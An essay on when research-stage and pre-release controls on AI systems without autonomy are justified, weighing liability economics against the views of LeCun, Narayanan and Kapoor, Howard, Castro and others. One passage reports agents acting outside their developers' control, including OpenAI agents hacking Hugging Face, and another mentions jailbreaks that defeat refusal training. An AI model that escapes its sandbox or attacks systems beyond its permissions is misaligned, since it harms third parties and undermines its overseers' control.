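# When research and pre-deployment controls are justified for AI systems lacking autonomy

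## What autonomy means, and when AI can be controlled

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much they can do without a person. Some answer questions, forecast outcomes or propose designs, and affect the world only when someone acts on the result. Others send messages, run code, buy goods or steer machines with little or no human approval. Governments and companies can control both kinds, with measures ranging from a duty to publish information to an outright ban. These controls can apply during research, before a product reaches the public, or once people are using it.

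People disagree about whether an AI system that cannot act on its own should face controls before its release, or even during research. Some think the law should regulate harmful uses and leave the technology alone. Others would control certain dangerous capabilities no matter who supplies the intent to use them, while others would make autonomy the trigger for controls. Some also argue that controls have to begin during development, because release may be too late. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "autonomy" to mean several different things.

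A model is a trained network that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. A system is the model plus the software, tools and permissions around it. Tool use is a model's ability to call other software, such as a browser, a code runner or a payment service. A scaffold is the software that runs a model in a loop, passes it results and carries out the actions it chooses. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and using tools. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a human approving each step. An agent has persistence if it keeps memory or continues to run across tasks, so that a goal outlasts one conversation.

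AI agents are now ordinary products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used ones and gives "autonomy & control" its own category, alongside others such as technical capabilities and safety. It states that it uses words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes and does not attribute human-like intention to the software. It is sensible to read such words this way throughout the subject.

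### Three kinds of incapacity

A system may be unable to cause harm by itself because it lacks skill, access, or initiative. Skill is the ability to do what a harmful act requires, such as finding a flaw in a program or designing a toxic molecule. Access is a means of affecting the world, such as an internet connection, a bank account, or laboratory equipment. A system has initiative to the extent that it starts and continues a course of action without waiting for a person. Four examples show that a system can have some of these properties without the others.

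| System | Skill | Access | Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule-design program | High, in one field | None: somebody must make the compound | None: it runs when a chemist starts it |
| Chatbot without tools | Broad | Only through the people who read its answers | Little: it replies, then waits |
| Agent with tools | Broad | As far as its permissions reach | Partial: it picks the steps toward a goal that a person set, then stops |
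| Agent that keeps running | Broad | As far as its permissions reach | High: it takes up new tasks with nobody starting each one |

The molecule-design program is a difficult case because it has no access or initiative, and so practically no autonomy, but it may have the skill that a would-be poisoner lacks. A person with a laboratory can supply the access and initiative. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. The system's contribution is measured by uplift, which is how much more the person can do with it than with the other means available. A program that returns what any textbook contains gives little uplift, even if its output looks alarming.

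Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, draw similar distinctions, grading agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, their term for the power to affect an environment, is closest to access. It depends on how much an agent can change and on the kind of environment it acts in. In a simulated environment, people can often reset what the agent has done. In a mediated one, the agent influences the outside world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical one, it acts on objects directly. A program that executes trades worth millions has far more efficacy than one that can only recommend trades, even if both have the same financial skill.

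Their profiles rate actual systems on scales from 0 to 5. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets a 3 for autonomy, since it evaluates positions and plays moves without human oversight, but only a 1 for efficacy, since it can affect nothing beyond the game. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools, gets a 2 on both. Its efficacy score reflects that it cannot take actions online but can influence what people think and decide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets a 3 on both, and its goal complexity is also one level higher than ChatGPT-3.5's. Comparing the two chat models doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because they also differ in reasoning ability, and the levels are judgments rather than measurements.

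A chatbot's lack of access protects people only as well as the humans who act on its output check it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, hold that AI which only analyses and presents information does not change who is legally responsible, since a human makes the final decision "in theory at least". They see a clear risk that staff will at some point stop using their own judgment and approve whatever the system suggests. If people carry out every recommendation a chatbot makes, it effectively has access.

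For agents with tools, Reed and colleagues split initiative into two parts. The user keeps goal autonomy, the choice of what to pursue, and the agent has solution autonomy, the choice of how to pursue it. An agent told to book the cheapest journey decides which sites to visit and in what order, and this freedom can make its behavior unpredictable even when the goal is harmless. An agent that runs continuously has more initiative. Somebody set its goal, perhaps weeks ago, but nobody starts each new task, and memory lets it carry a plan from one task to the next. It has all three properties to some degree, so safety depends on the remaining limits on its skill and permissions.

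The three incapacities also differ in how long they last. Skill comes mostly from training and stays with the model. Access and initiative depend on the software around the model, so a later user can add them with a scaffold, without retraining the model.

### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and grades it by what is left for the user to do. To show that this can vary while everything else stays fixed, the paper takes a single agent with the same model, tools and computer and gives it the same request at every level, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

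At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and opens the browser, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks (such as data analysis) and can take over the agent's work at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and works for longer periods, asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge, and revises its plan in response, but the user may be unable to take direct control. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read an activity log and use an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise influence the agent.

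Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Limiting an agent's tools restricts its agency. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator has low agency but high autonomy, because it runs continuously in the background and works through large volumes of sums without supervision. In terms of the three incapacities, this agent has initiative but almost no access, so there is little reason to fear it.

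Other scales tie autonomy more closely to capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted theirs from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars, and an agent moves up it partly by becoming able to do more tasks alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and agrees with Feng and colleagues that such benchmarks are not enough on their own.

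Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation." The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user begins to help, at first only with approvals, then with advice, then with more, until the agent passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its autonomy level. This procedure does not fully separate autonomy from capability. The result does reflect the agent's design, since an agent that must wait for approval will stall when it works alone. But if two agents have the same design, the more skilled one will need less help and be rated more autonomous.

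A regulator using the five levels would need to check who or what the "user" is, because Feng and colleagues allow it to be another AI agent. A level 1 agent may therefore take its orders from software, with no human involved. Neighbouring levels can also differ very little. Feng and colleagues describe a level 5 agent that earns revenue by itself and a level 4 agent that fails alone but succeeds once a user gives a simple approval. A safety policy that tests only for unaided success would rate the level 4 agent as safer, although the risks are similar. Approval helps only if the person approving pays attention, and Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping among the open problems of level 4.

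They propose an autonomy certificate, in which a third party such as a government institute states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. Because later design changes can alter an agent's autonomy, changing the tools or the environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.

### Stages of development and types of control

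A rule can apply to an AI system at any of five stages. Research covers experiments with methods and models, many of which never lead to a product. Training is the computation that produces a particular model. Internal use is the developer's use of a model it has not released, for instance to write code. Release makes the model or system available to people outside the developer's organization, either through the developer's servers or as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Use is everything those people then do with it.

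Research-stage controls apply to experiments, training or internal use, while the developer must satisfy pre-deployment controls before release. Internal use counts as part of the research stage even though the model may be finished. This matters for agents because an unreleased agent with permissions on the developer's computers can already affect those computers.

Controls range from light to heavy. Disclosure rules require a developer to tell the public or an authority what it is building and what it has found. Testing rules require it to look for dangerous skills and failures, and security rules require it to protect the model from theft and tampering. Access limits restrict who may use a model or which of its functions they may use. A permit rule requires an authority's consent before anyone proceeds, and a ban prohibits the activity altogether. This order is rough because the burden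 of a control also depends on the stage at which it applies. A permit requirement for release affects developers who have a finished model to release, while one for research would affect every laboratory with an idea, including the many whose ideas will never produce anything dangerous. Security rules make research more expensive and less convenient but allow it to continue.

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the law and economics scholar Steven Shavell (2003) distinguishes three times when the law can intervene: before an act, after an act but before any harm, and after harm. Refusing a licence to operate a nuclear plant prevents the act. Fining a hotel that has no sprinklers punishes the act whether or not a fire breaks out. Courts award damages only after harm has occurred. AI development is a series of acts, so the same rule can count as early or late depending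 on which act it is compared with. A test that a developer must pass before release, for example, comes after training but before use. Shavell allows for such series of acts. In his example, the authorities may prevent a shooting because someone has already brandished a gun.

### When to act before harm occurs

Liability and regulation are the two main instruments for controlling risky activities. Liability makes whoever causes harm compensate the victims afterwards, and the prospect of paying gives a reason to take care beforehand. Regulation sets requirements in advance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) identifies four factors that bear on the choice: who knows the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and administrative cost.

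Liability often has an advantage over regulation because those who run a risky activity tend to understand it better than officials do, and the threat of damages leaves the choice of precautions to them. Shavell argues that sanctions imposed after harm become more attractive when officials do not know how dangerous an act is, because the harm is evidence of danger. Regulation has the advantage when the state knows more, as when it has learned that an insecticide causes cancer and users have not, although the state could then inform them. AI fits neither case neatly. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which developers know a model's limitations and failure modes but not how people will use it, while users know their own purposes but may not know the failure modes. When no one has all the relevant knowledge, early rules may be most useful for producing information, which is a reason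 to require disclosure and testing before stricter controls.

The ability to pay matters because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls this the judgment-proof problem and notes that individuals and firms often cause harms well beyond their assets. In Shavell's example, an act brings a person a benefit of 50 and carries a 10% chance of harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act is undesirable. If the penalty comes only after harm occurs, it deters only someone with at least 500 to lose, since a tenth of 500 is 50. A penalty of 100 that is certain to follow the act, whether or not harm occurs, deters anyone with assets of at least 50. A very large AI company might be able to pay for a disaster that costs billions, but a start-up, a university group or an anonymous person who modifies an open-weight model could not.

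Injurers can also avoid being sued when the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives health and environmental risks as typical cases. When someone misuses AI, that person stands between the developer and the victim, and several companies in the supply chain may too. If only one injurer in four ever pays, courts can make up for it by awarding four times the harm, but larger awards are more likely to exceed what the injurer owns.

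Administrative cost tends to count against early rules when harm is rare, because a liability system costs money only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to examine safe cases as well as dangerous ones. Shavell's example of absurdly expensive prevention is a police officer in every car. But liability is expensive too, with administrative costs of a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives, according to estimates Shavell cites. Prevention is sometimes cheaper, as when a fence around a reservoir saves the expense of patrols to catch polluters.

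Shavell also points out that an injurer who takes due care pays nothing under a negligence rule, so the rule does not restrain how much of a risky activity the injurer carries on. Nor does it restrain other conduct that courts would find hard to include in a standard of care, and Shavell gives research and development as an example. A court can judge whether a developer tested its product, but would struggle to judge whether it chose the right line of research. Strict liability, under which the injurer pays however careful it was, would in principle restrain all of this conduct, but only for injurers who can pay and are sued.

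The 1983 model puts the argument into algebra. A party spends x on care, the probability p(x) of an accident falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society wants the lowest total of care and expected harm:

x + p(x) · h

A party that faces only liability minimises something else. If y stands for its assets and q for the probability that it faces suit after an accident, its own expected cost is

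x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

When q is below 1 or y is below h, the party has too little at stake in avoiding the accident, so it takes too little care. A regulator cannot observe each party's h, so it sets one standard to suit the average, which is too strict for the least dangerous parties and too lax for the most dangerous. Shavell proves that regulation beats liability when q or y is low enough, or when the parties are similar enough in the harm they could do. Using both together is best unless q or y is so low that liability adds nothing, or so high that liability suffices alone. With both in place, the regulator can set a lower standard, because liability pushes the more dangerous parties to exceed it. AI systems without autonomy range from spelling checkers to molecule-design programs, so one standard for all of them would fit badly.

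Liability is not the only possible substitute for an early control. Others include rules on use, monitoring after release, and resilience, meaning society's capacity to prevent, absorb and repair harm wherever it comes from, by means such as patching or screening. Shavell's criterion extends to all of these. For any measure,

net gain = (chance of harm without it − chance of harm with it) × size of harm − cost

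An early control is justified if its net gain is positive and larger than that of the best later measure. The net gain has to account for what people lose when the control delays or prevents useful work. For research, this may well be the largest loss, and it is certainly among the hardest to estimate.

A hypothetical AI system has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. These figures, and all those that follow, are invented. An early control halves the chance of harm, and a cheaper, later measure reduces it by slightly less.

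| Measure | Cost | Chance of harm with it | Expected harm avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early control | $20 million | 0.5% | $50 million | $30 million |
| Later measure, in time | $5 million | 0.6% | $40 million | $35 million |
| Later measure, system too fast for it | $5 million | 0.9% | $10 million | $5 million |

If the later measure works in time, it is better than the early control by $5 million, even though it prevents less harm. If the system acts too fast for the later measure to work, the early control is better by $25 million. The two are equally good when the later measure reduces the chance to 0.65%.

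The three incapacities affect different terms of the sum. Skill largely determines how big the harm could be, and access affects how likely it is. Initiative matters most for the later measure, because a system that waits for a person leaves time for somebody to notice and intervene. After a molecule-design program produces a dangerous structure, for example, it does nothing while someone obtains the materials and makes the compound. An agent that keeps running may leave no such interval. Lack of autonomy is therefore a reason to expect more from later measures, but it does not make the harm smaller.

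The ranking also depends on the initial chance, which for new technology is mostly guesswork. Assume the costs are unchanged, the early control still removes half the risk, and the later measure works in time and removes two fifths. If the initial chance is 0.1%, neither measure is worth its cost. At 10%, the early control gains $480 million and the later measure $395 million. The early control gains more than the later one once the initial chance exceeds 1.5%, even though the system's speed has not changed.

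A regulator can sometimes use both measures. If they work independently, together they cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.3%. This avoids $70 million of expected harm at a cost of $25 million, and the net gain of $45 million is larger than either measure achieves alone. If they mostly catch the same failures, the early control adds cost but prevents little additional harm. When the later measure works in time, adding the early control is worth its cost only if the two together bring the chance of harm below 0.4%.

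## The case for regulating uses and leaving research free

Several prominent computer scientists think the law should regulate what people do with AI but not restrict developing it. A system without autonomy does nothing until a person acts, and they think legal controls can wait until then.

### Research and products

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on neural networks, and led AI research at Facebook, now Meta, for years. In 2021 he told AFP that he generally favoured regulating "a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, he supported rules for products that reach people but compared delaying research to obscurantism, in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month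 Pause (Transcript)*. Later that year he called regulating research and development "incredibly counterproductive", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He accused leading AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established firms from competitors.

LeCun's best-known analogy is the jet engine. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe before anybody had invented one. Engineers learn how a machine fails by building and testing it, so anyone who writes the rules earlier has to guess at the design. In the Time interview *Yann LeCun*, he adds that airliners became very safe through decades of careful engineering, and that it would be stupid to fill an untested jet with a thousand passengers. Time's editors inserted a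 note on the harm caused by aviation's trial and error.

The jet analogy supports free research better than it supports free release. LeCun assumes that a manufacturer tests a jet before selling tickets, and a law requiring such tests would be a pre-deployment control. The analogy also assumes that the dangerous machine does not exist yet, which is easier to defend for human-level AI than for particular skills. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), LeCun said that language models mostly store and repeat knowledge but can invent in coding and mathematics. People also need coding skill to find and exploit software flaws, so a system can have a dangerous skill while falling well short of human-level intelligence.

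LeCun, who now chairs the company AMI Labs, has kept his position. In January 2026 he told a British parliamentary group to regulate any deployment that may have a big impact on people's rights, but not research and development, according to CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026). He also said today's agents are badly designed because they cannot predict the consequences of their actions.

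Several incidents followed in which agents acted outside their developers' control. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents. He considers them entirely preventable and blames poor oversight and leaky sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted software). But if the remedy is a better sandbox, the developer has to provide it, and a law requiring one would regulate development. In Seoul that October, LeCun said that developing AI is safer than building jets once suitable safety standards exist, according to a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). That leaves open who should set the standards. A program that only returns text or molecular structures cannot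 get out of a sandbox, so his line between research and use is much easier to maintain for such systems.

### Who would hold the full model

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) gives a more detailed version of LeCun's worry about capture in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable general models.

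Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general model will never do harm, because people can use it for almost any task, just as they can a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on a guarantee has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow access only through a narrow service, such as a chatbot. The company's own staff keep the full model, which they can study, modify and use to build better ones, so they become extremely powerful if AI does. Everyone else then has a strong motive to train their own model or steal one, and theft is feasible because a model is only a large collection of numbers.

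Howard argues that controls would shut some people out but fail to stop others. In his view, organisations with about $100 million to spend, his 2023 figure for training a leading model, would get full access, and so would people willing to use bribery or blackmail. Law-abiding people without such money would get only the restricted service.

This argument is strongest against licences, because a licensing board decides who may compete. It is much weaker against a duty to disclose, which excludes nobody. Howard himself would require people to disclose when they connect an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and would require safety checks and audits before some of those connections. These rules regulate use, but they apply when a system gains access, so regulating use can still mean acting before any harm occurs.

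The argument is also weaker for narrow tools. Keeping a program that designs toxic molecules from the public gives its owner an advantage in toxicology and little else. The white paper that Howard criticises excluded such models from its proposals, on the grounds that more targeted rules might suit them better.

Howard also argues that models are mathematical functions that take in numbers and return different numbers, and that they cannot cause harm until someone uses them. He concludes that developing a model cannot be a harmful activity and that there is no need to ensure safety at that point. His premise is true of a model stored on a disk, but developers run their models constantly while training and testing them, so use begins long before release. Some laws also apply before any harm occurs, as Shavell's example of the brandished gun shows.

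### Defences outside the model

Two other computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, give the fullest theory behind the position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades as people and institutions adapted. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and hold that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI.

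In fields where mistakes can do serious harm, adoption has been slow, partly because regulators already supervise those fields. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, a medical software company. It looked accurate in internal tests, but its use in hospitals revealed that it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do to treat sepsis, so in testing the tool had partly relied on doctors' own diagnoses. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures show how hard it is to anticipate real conditions during testing. Such failures are also a reason not to trust a certificate that a developer earns before anyone uses its product.

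Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse starts from a phishing attack, in which a criminal reads social media profiles, picks an employee to target, writes an email persuading them to give away a password, and then uses it. A model that helps with the email lacks the information to distinguish fraud from marketing, because the criminal purpose exists only in the attacker's plan. A developer who makes the model refuse will block honest marketers, while the attacker can disguise the request. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the main defences downstream, in email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. For biological weapons, they recommend controls on buying materials and ordering synthetic DNA.

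The case for regulating uses is strong for harms that depend on context, such as phishing. It is weaker for outputs that few people could want for an innocent purpose, such as a complete recipe for a nerve agent, because a developer can see the danger without knowing the user's plans.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject comparing early and late controls by their net gain. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but catastrophes caused by AI have no such record, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever forecast is right. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The missing record is a problem for their side too, since a government that declines to act is also relying on a guess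 about the probability of catastrophe. Their principle about freedom settles the matter by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction.

They still support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. They exclude military AI from their analysis and acknowledge that rules on use could fail if people adopted AI too fast for regulators to react. In 2025 they had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

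### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but thought that AI's risks justified "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concede that an attacker, unlike a business, can use AI without a slow adoption process. Their case against controls on models is therefore based on the cost of those controls and the availability of other defences.

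They propose three marks of an extraordinary intervention. The first is precaution, which means restricting an activity because of harm that people anticipate but have not yet seen. The second is limiting the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm. The third is bypassing normal government processes, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order. An intervention can have one mark without the others, and the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They write that precaution is sometimes warranted but needs more support when a less restrictive alternative exists.

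The objection that controls restrict people who aren't responsible for the harm is strongest for systems without autonomy. A poisoner who uses a molecule-design program supplies everything except the skill. Keeping the program off the market restricts its developer and every honest chemist who would have used it, though they have done no harm. The objection weakens as systems act more on their own, because an agent that picks its own steps may do damage that its user neither wanted nor foresaw. The people most directly responsible may then be those who built it or set its permissions.

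Even some systems that can only talk are exceptions. Ritchie (2026), in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a proposal addressed to Britain's Labour party, gives the example of a model that starts sexual conversations with children. Such a chatbot needs no tools or malicious user to do harm, because its output directly harms the child reading it. The developer is therefore the obvious party to regulate.

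Kapoor and Narayanan support their case with two American precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress passed a narrower version that covered only people who had knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. In the second case, the federal government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their communications, so it restricted exports of encryption software and proposed mandatory "backdoors" through which officials could read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

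Both episodes show officials underestimating the drawbacks of a broad restriction, but neither is a close match for AI. Encryption mainly protects its users, whereas the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. A model may also provide more uplift than a page of bomb instructions because it can answer questions when a reader gets stuck. The narrower law on bomb instructions also covers more than use, since it can punish someone who never touched a bomb but shared instructions knowing what they were for. By the same reasoning, a developer that knowingly helped a particular criminal would have little protection, while one that knew only that some unknown customer might misuse its model would have much more.

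Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge counterexamples, such as the expansion of FBI surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite. They rate voluntary testing before release as relatively low on their scale. The table applies the marks to that measure and four others, but only the rating for voluntary testing comes from them.

| Measure | Precautionary? | Restricts people not responsible? | Bypasses normal government? |
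|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing before release | Yes | Slightly | Partly, if it rests on an executive order |
| Licence for every release, required by statute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on describing bomb-making online (first draft) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on knowingly aiding a crime with instructions | No | No | No |
| Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders | Yes | Slightly | No |

The last row is awkward for their argument. They recommend screening as a form of resilience, yet it is done before any harm occurs, and the delay and expense fall on DNA suppliers and honest biologists, who are no more responsible for bioterrorism than an AI company is. If screening is acceptable because its burden is small, then a light control on models could be acceptable for the same reason. The marks are most useful for identifying heavy restrictions, and they give no basis for choosing between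 a light control on a model and a light control further downstream.

### Approval before release

The strictest control under discussion in Washington in 2026 was mandatory government approval. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order requiring advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. That May, Castro (2026) accepted in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that worries about AI and cybersecurity were legitimate, but rejected the comparison.

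Castro regards models as information products that resemble software, publications or speech, unlike drugs, which act physically on the body. American law does not require authors to get permission before they publish, but it punishes fraud, defamation and incitement afterwards. One narrow exception requires former national security officials to submit their books for review, and it has led to years of disputes over delays and restrictions on legitimate speech.

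The comparison with publishing fits systems without autonomy best. It fits agents badly because, unlike books, they can take actions such as logging in to a bank account. Even for a chatbot the comparison is incomplete, because a book gives every reader the same text while a chatbot can tailor its answer to one reader's problem.

Castro also complains that approval would be too slow. Companies often develop new models within months, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. A delay that long would plainly be ruinous, but the comparison doesn't show that a review of AI models would have to take years. Castro does want the government to test frontier models, and he would give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates them in partnership with their developers. He and the supporters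 of approval therefore agree that officials should examine models, but disagree about whether officials should be able to refuse approval.

Castro has a strong reason for not letting the government hold up commercial releases, because approval would become political. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was in a dispute with the US Department of War. Castro suggests that the dispute would have looked very different if the US government had been able to hold up every commercial release. Companies would learn to cultivate officials instead of improving their products.

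Events soon supported his view of how governments behave. By June 2026 the United States was blocking foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos 5, and LeCun compared this to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). Ritchie notes that the US government cut off access to Fable after its release, and that Britain had no say. But the episode also shows that political interference can happen without formal pre-approval. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might restrain officials more than improvised orders do. It would also avoid bypassing normal government, though it would still be precautionary and restrict developers who had done no harm.

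Castro's last objection is that an American approval requirement would not bind developers abroad, whose open-weight models anyone can download. How much this matters depends on how far those models lag behind the ones a regulator could hold back.

### When the means are already out

A rule on use can punish a person who misuses a model, but by then many others may have the same model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the US Congress in 2023 that once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no way to monitor how people use the model or to take it back. Yann LeCun replied that November that Amodei exaggerates the dangers to make open models illegal and stay in control, according to Faisal (2026), *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*. Anthropic says it never sought a ban. Even if LeCun is right about Amodei's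 motives, a developer still cannot take back a model after releasing its weights.

Kapoor and Narayanan's better answer is that restriction gains little time. They estimate that the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of widely available ones. Nuclear non-proliferation could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, but the techniques for building AI are widely known. A government determined to keep its lead would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable models over the internet, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop.

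Ritchie raises a different objection, about who can carry out a rule most cheaply. If a government wants models to resist attempts to defeat their safeguards, it is easier to ask the few companies that build them than thousands of intermediaries who lack the expertise and the means. Motoring law sets rules for drivers but also requires manufacturers to fit seatbelts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers of general models cannot foresee every setting in which people will use them, and so cannot manage the risks of each one. The two arguments are compatible, because developers are well placed to fix properties that a model carries everywhere, such as weak safeguards, while a hospital or a bank is better placed to judge whether a system suits its own work. A government could also place duties on the developer as an organisation, without licensing each model or each use.

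Ritchie thinks that downstream defences will also be too weak against some threats, because making a dangerous virus is much easier than stopping one. An attacker can try again if a virus fails, but a late vaccine leaves people unprotected. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a bioattack still requires materials, equipment and practical know-how, and that governments can guard each of these now. They also accept that good pre-release testing can give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities. How much a head start of a few months helps depends on whether software makers patch their products and suppliers begin screening orders in that time.

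## The case for controlling dangerous capabilities, whoever supplies the intent

To cause grave harm, a person needs the intent, the skill, the materials and the opportunity. Supporters of capability controls hold that the law should restrict access to whichever of these is scarcest, and that for some harms this is skill. If an AI system supplies the skill, it matters little that a human supplies the intent, because people with the intent already exist. Governments guard enriched uranium for similar reasons, even though it threatens nobody until somebody builds a bomb.

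Suppose that 10,000 people would like to poison a city and one of them knows how. A program that teaches one in a hundred of them raises the number of dangerous people to about 100, even though it does nothing until somebody asks. But if the poison requires an ingredient that only three of the 10,000 can obtain, the program can make at most three people dangerous. The argument for controls therefore depends on whether knowledge or something else is scarce, and the answer differs between chemistry, biology, persuasion and code-breaking.

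### Three problems with general models

The best-known version of the argument is in the white paper that Howard attacked, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper covers highly capable general models that could severely threaten public safety, for example by letting a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. It describes three problems that rules for particular uses would leave unsolved.

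One reason to control dangerous capabilities directly is that they can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have improved quite suddenly. Some researchers dispute whether these jumps are real. Even if they are not, nobody can test a general model on every task, and users keep finding new abilities after release. For instance, users discovered that telling a model to reason step by step makes it much better at solving problems. A developer may therefore release a dangerous capability without knowing about it, and a regulator who supervises hospitals and power stations would not see a criminal who finds it.

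Released models are also hard to keep safe. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users have found prompts, known as jailbreaks, that defeat this training. Anderljung and colleagues accept that harm often depends on a context the developer cannot see, a point Narayanan and Kapoor later made about phishing. Anderljung and colleagues still want developers to assess the risks before release and use the results to decide whether and how to release a model.

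The last problem is that capabilities spread. In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Models spread when developers publish them, competitors reproduce them or thieves steal them. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. The following month, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such rapid spread also makes restriction less effective, because it gains little time.

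None of these problems requires autonomy, so the argument applies to a chatbot that can only talk. It applies less well to narrow tools, because unexpected capabilities come mostly from generality, and the developer of a molecule-design program knows what it designs. Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models, but they argue that anyone who builds a model to maximise toxicity intends or at least foresees the danger, which makes liability easier to impose. They also call for urgent changes to existing laws that fail to cover such cases.

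### The comparison with pathogen research

Governments already control one kind of research because of what it might produce, whatever the researchers intend. In May 2024 the US government published a policy on "dual use research of concern" and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It required federally funded scientists to assess, before they began, whether an experiment could reasonably be expected to have certain results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily among people. If so, their institution and the funding agency had to review the risks and agree on precautions. The policy encouraged, but did not require, oversight of computer models that could help design such pathogens.

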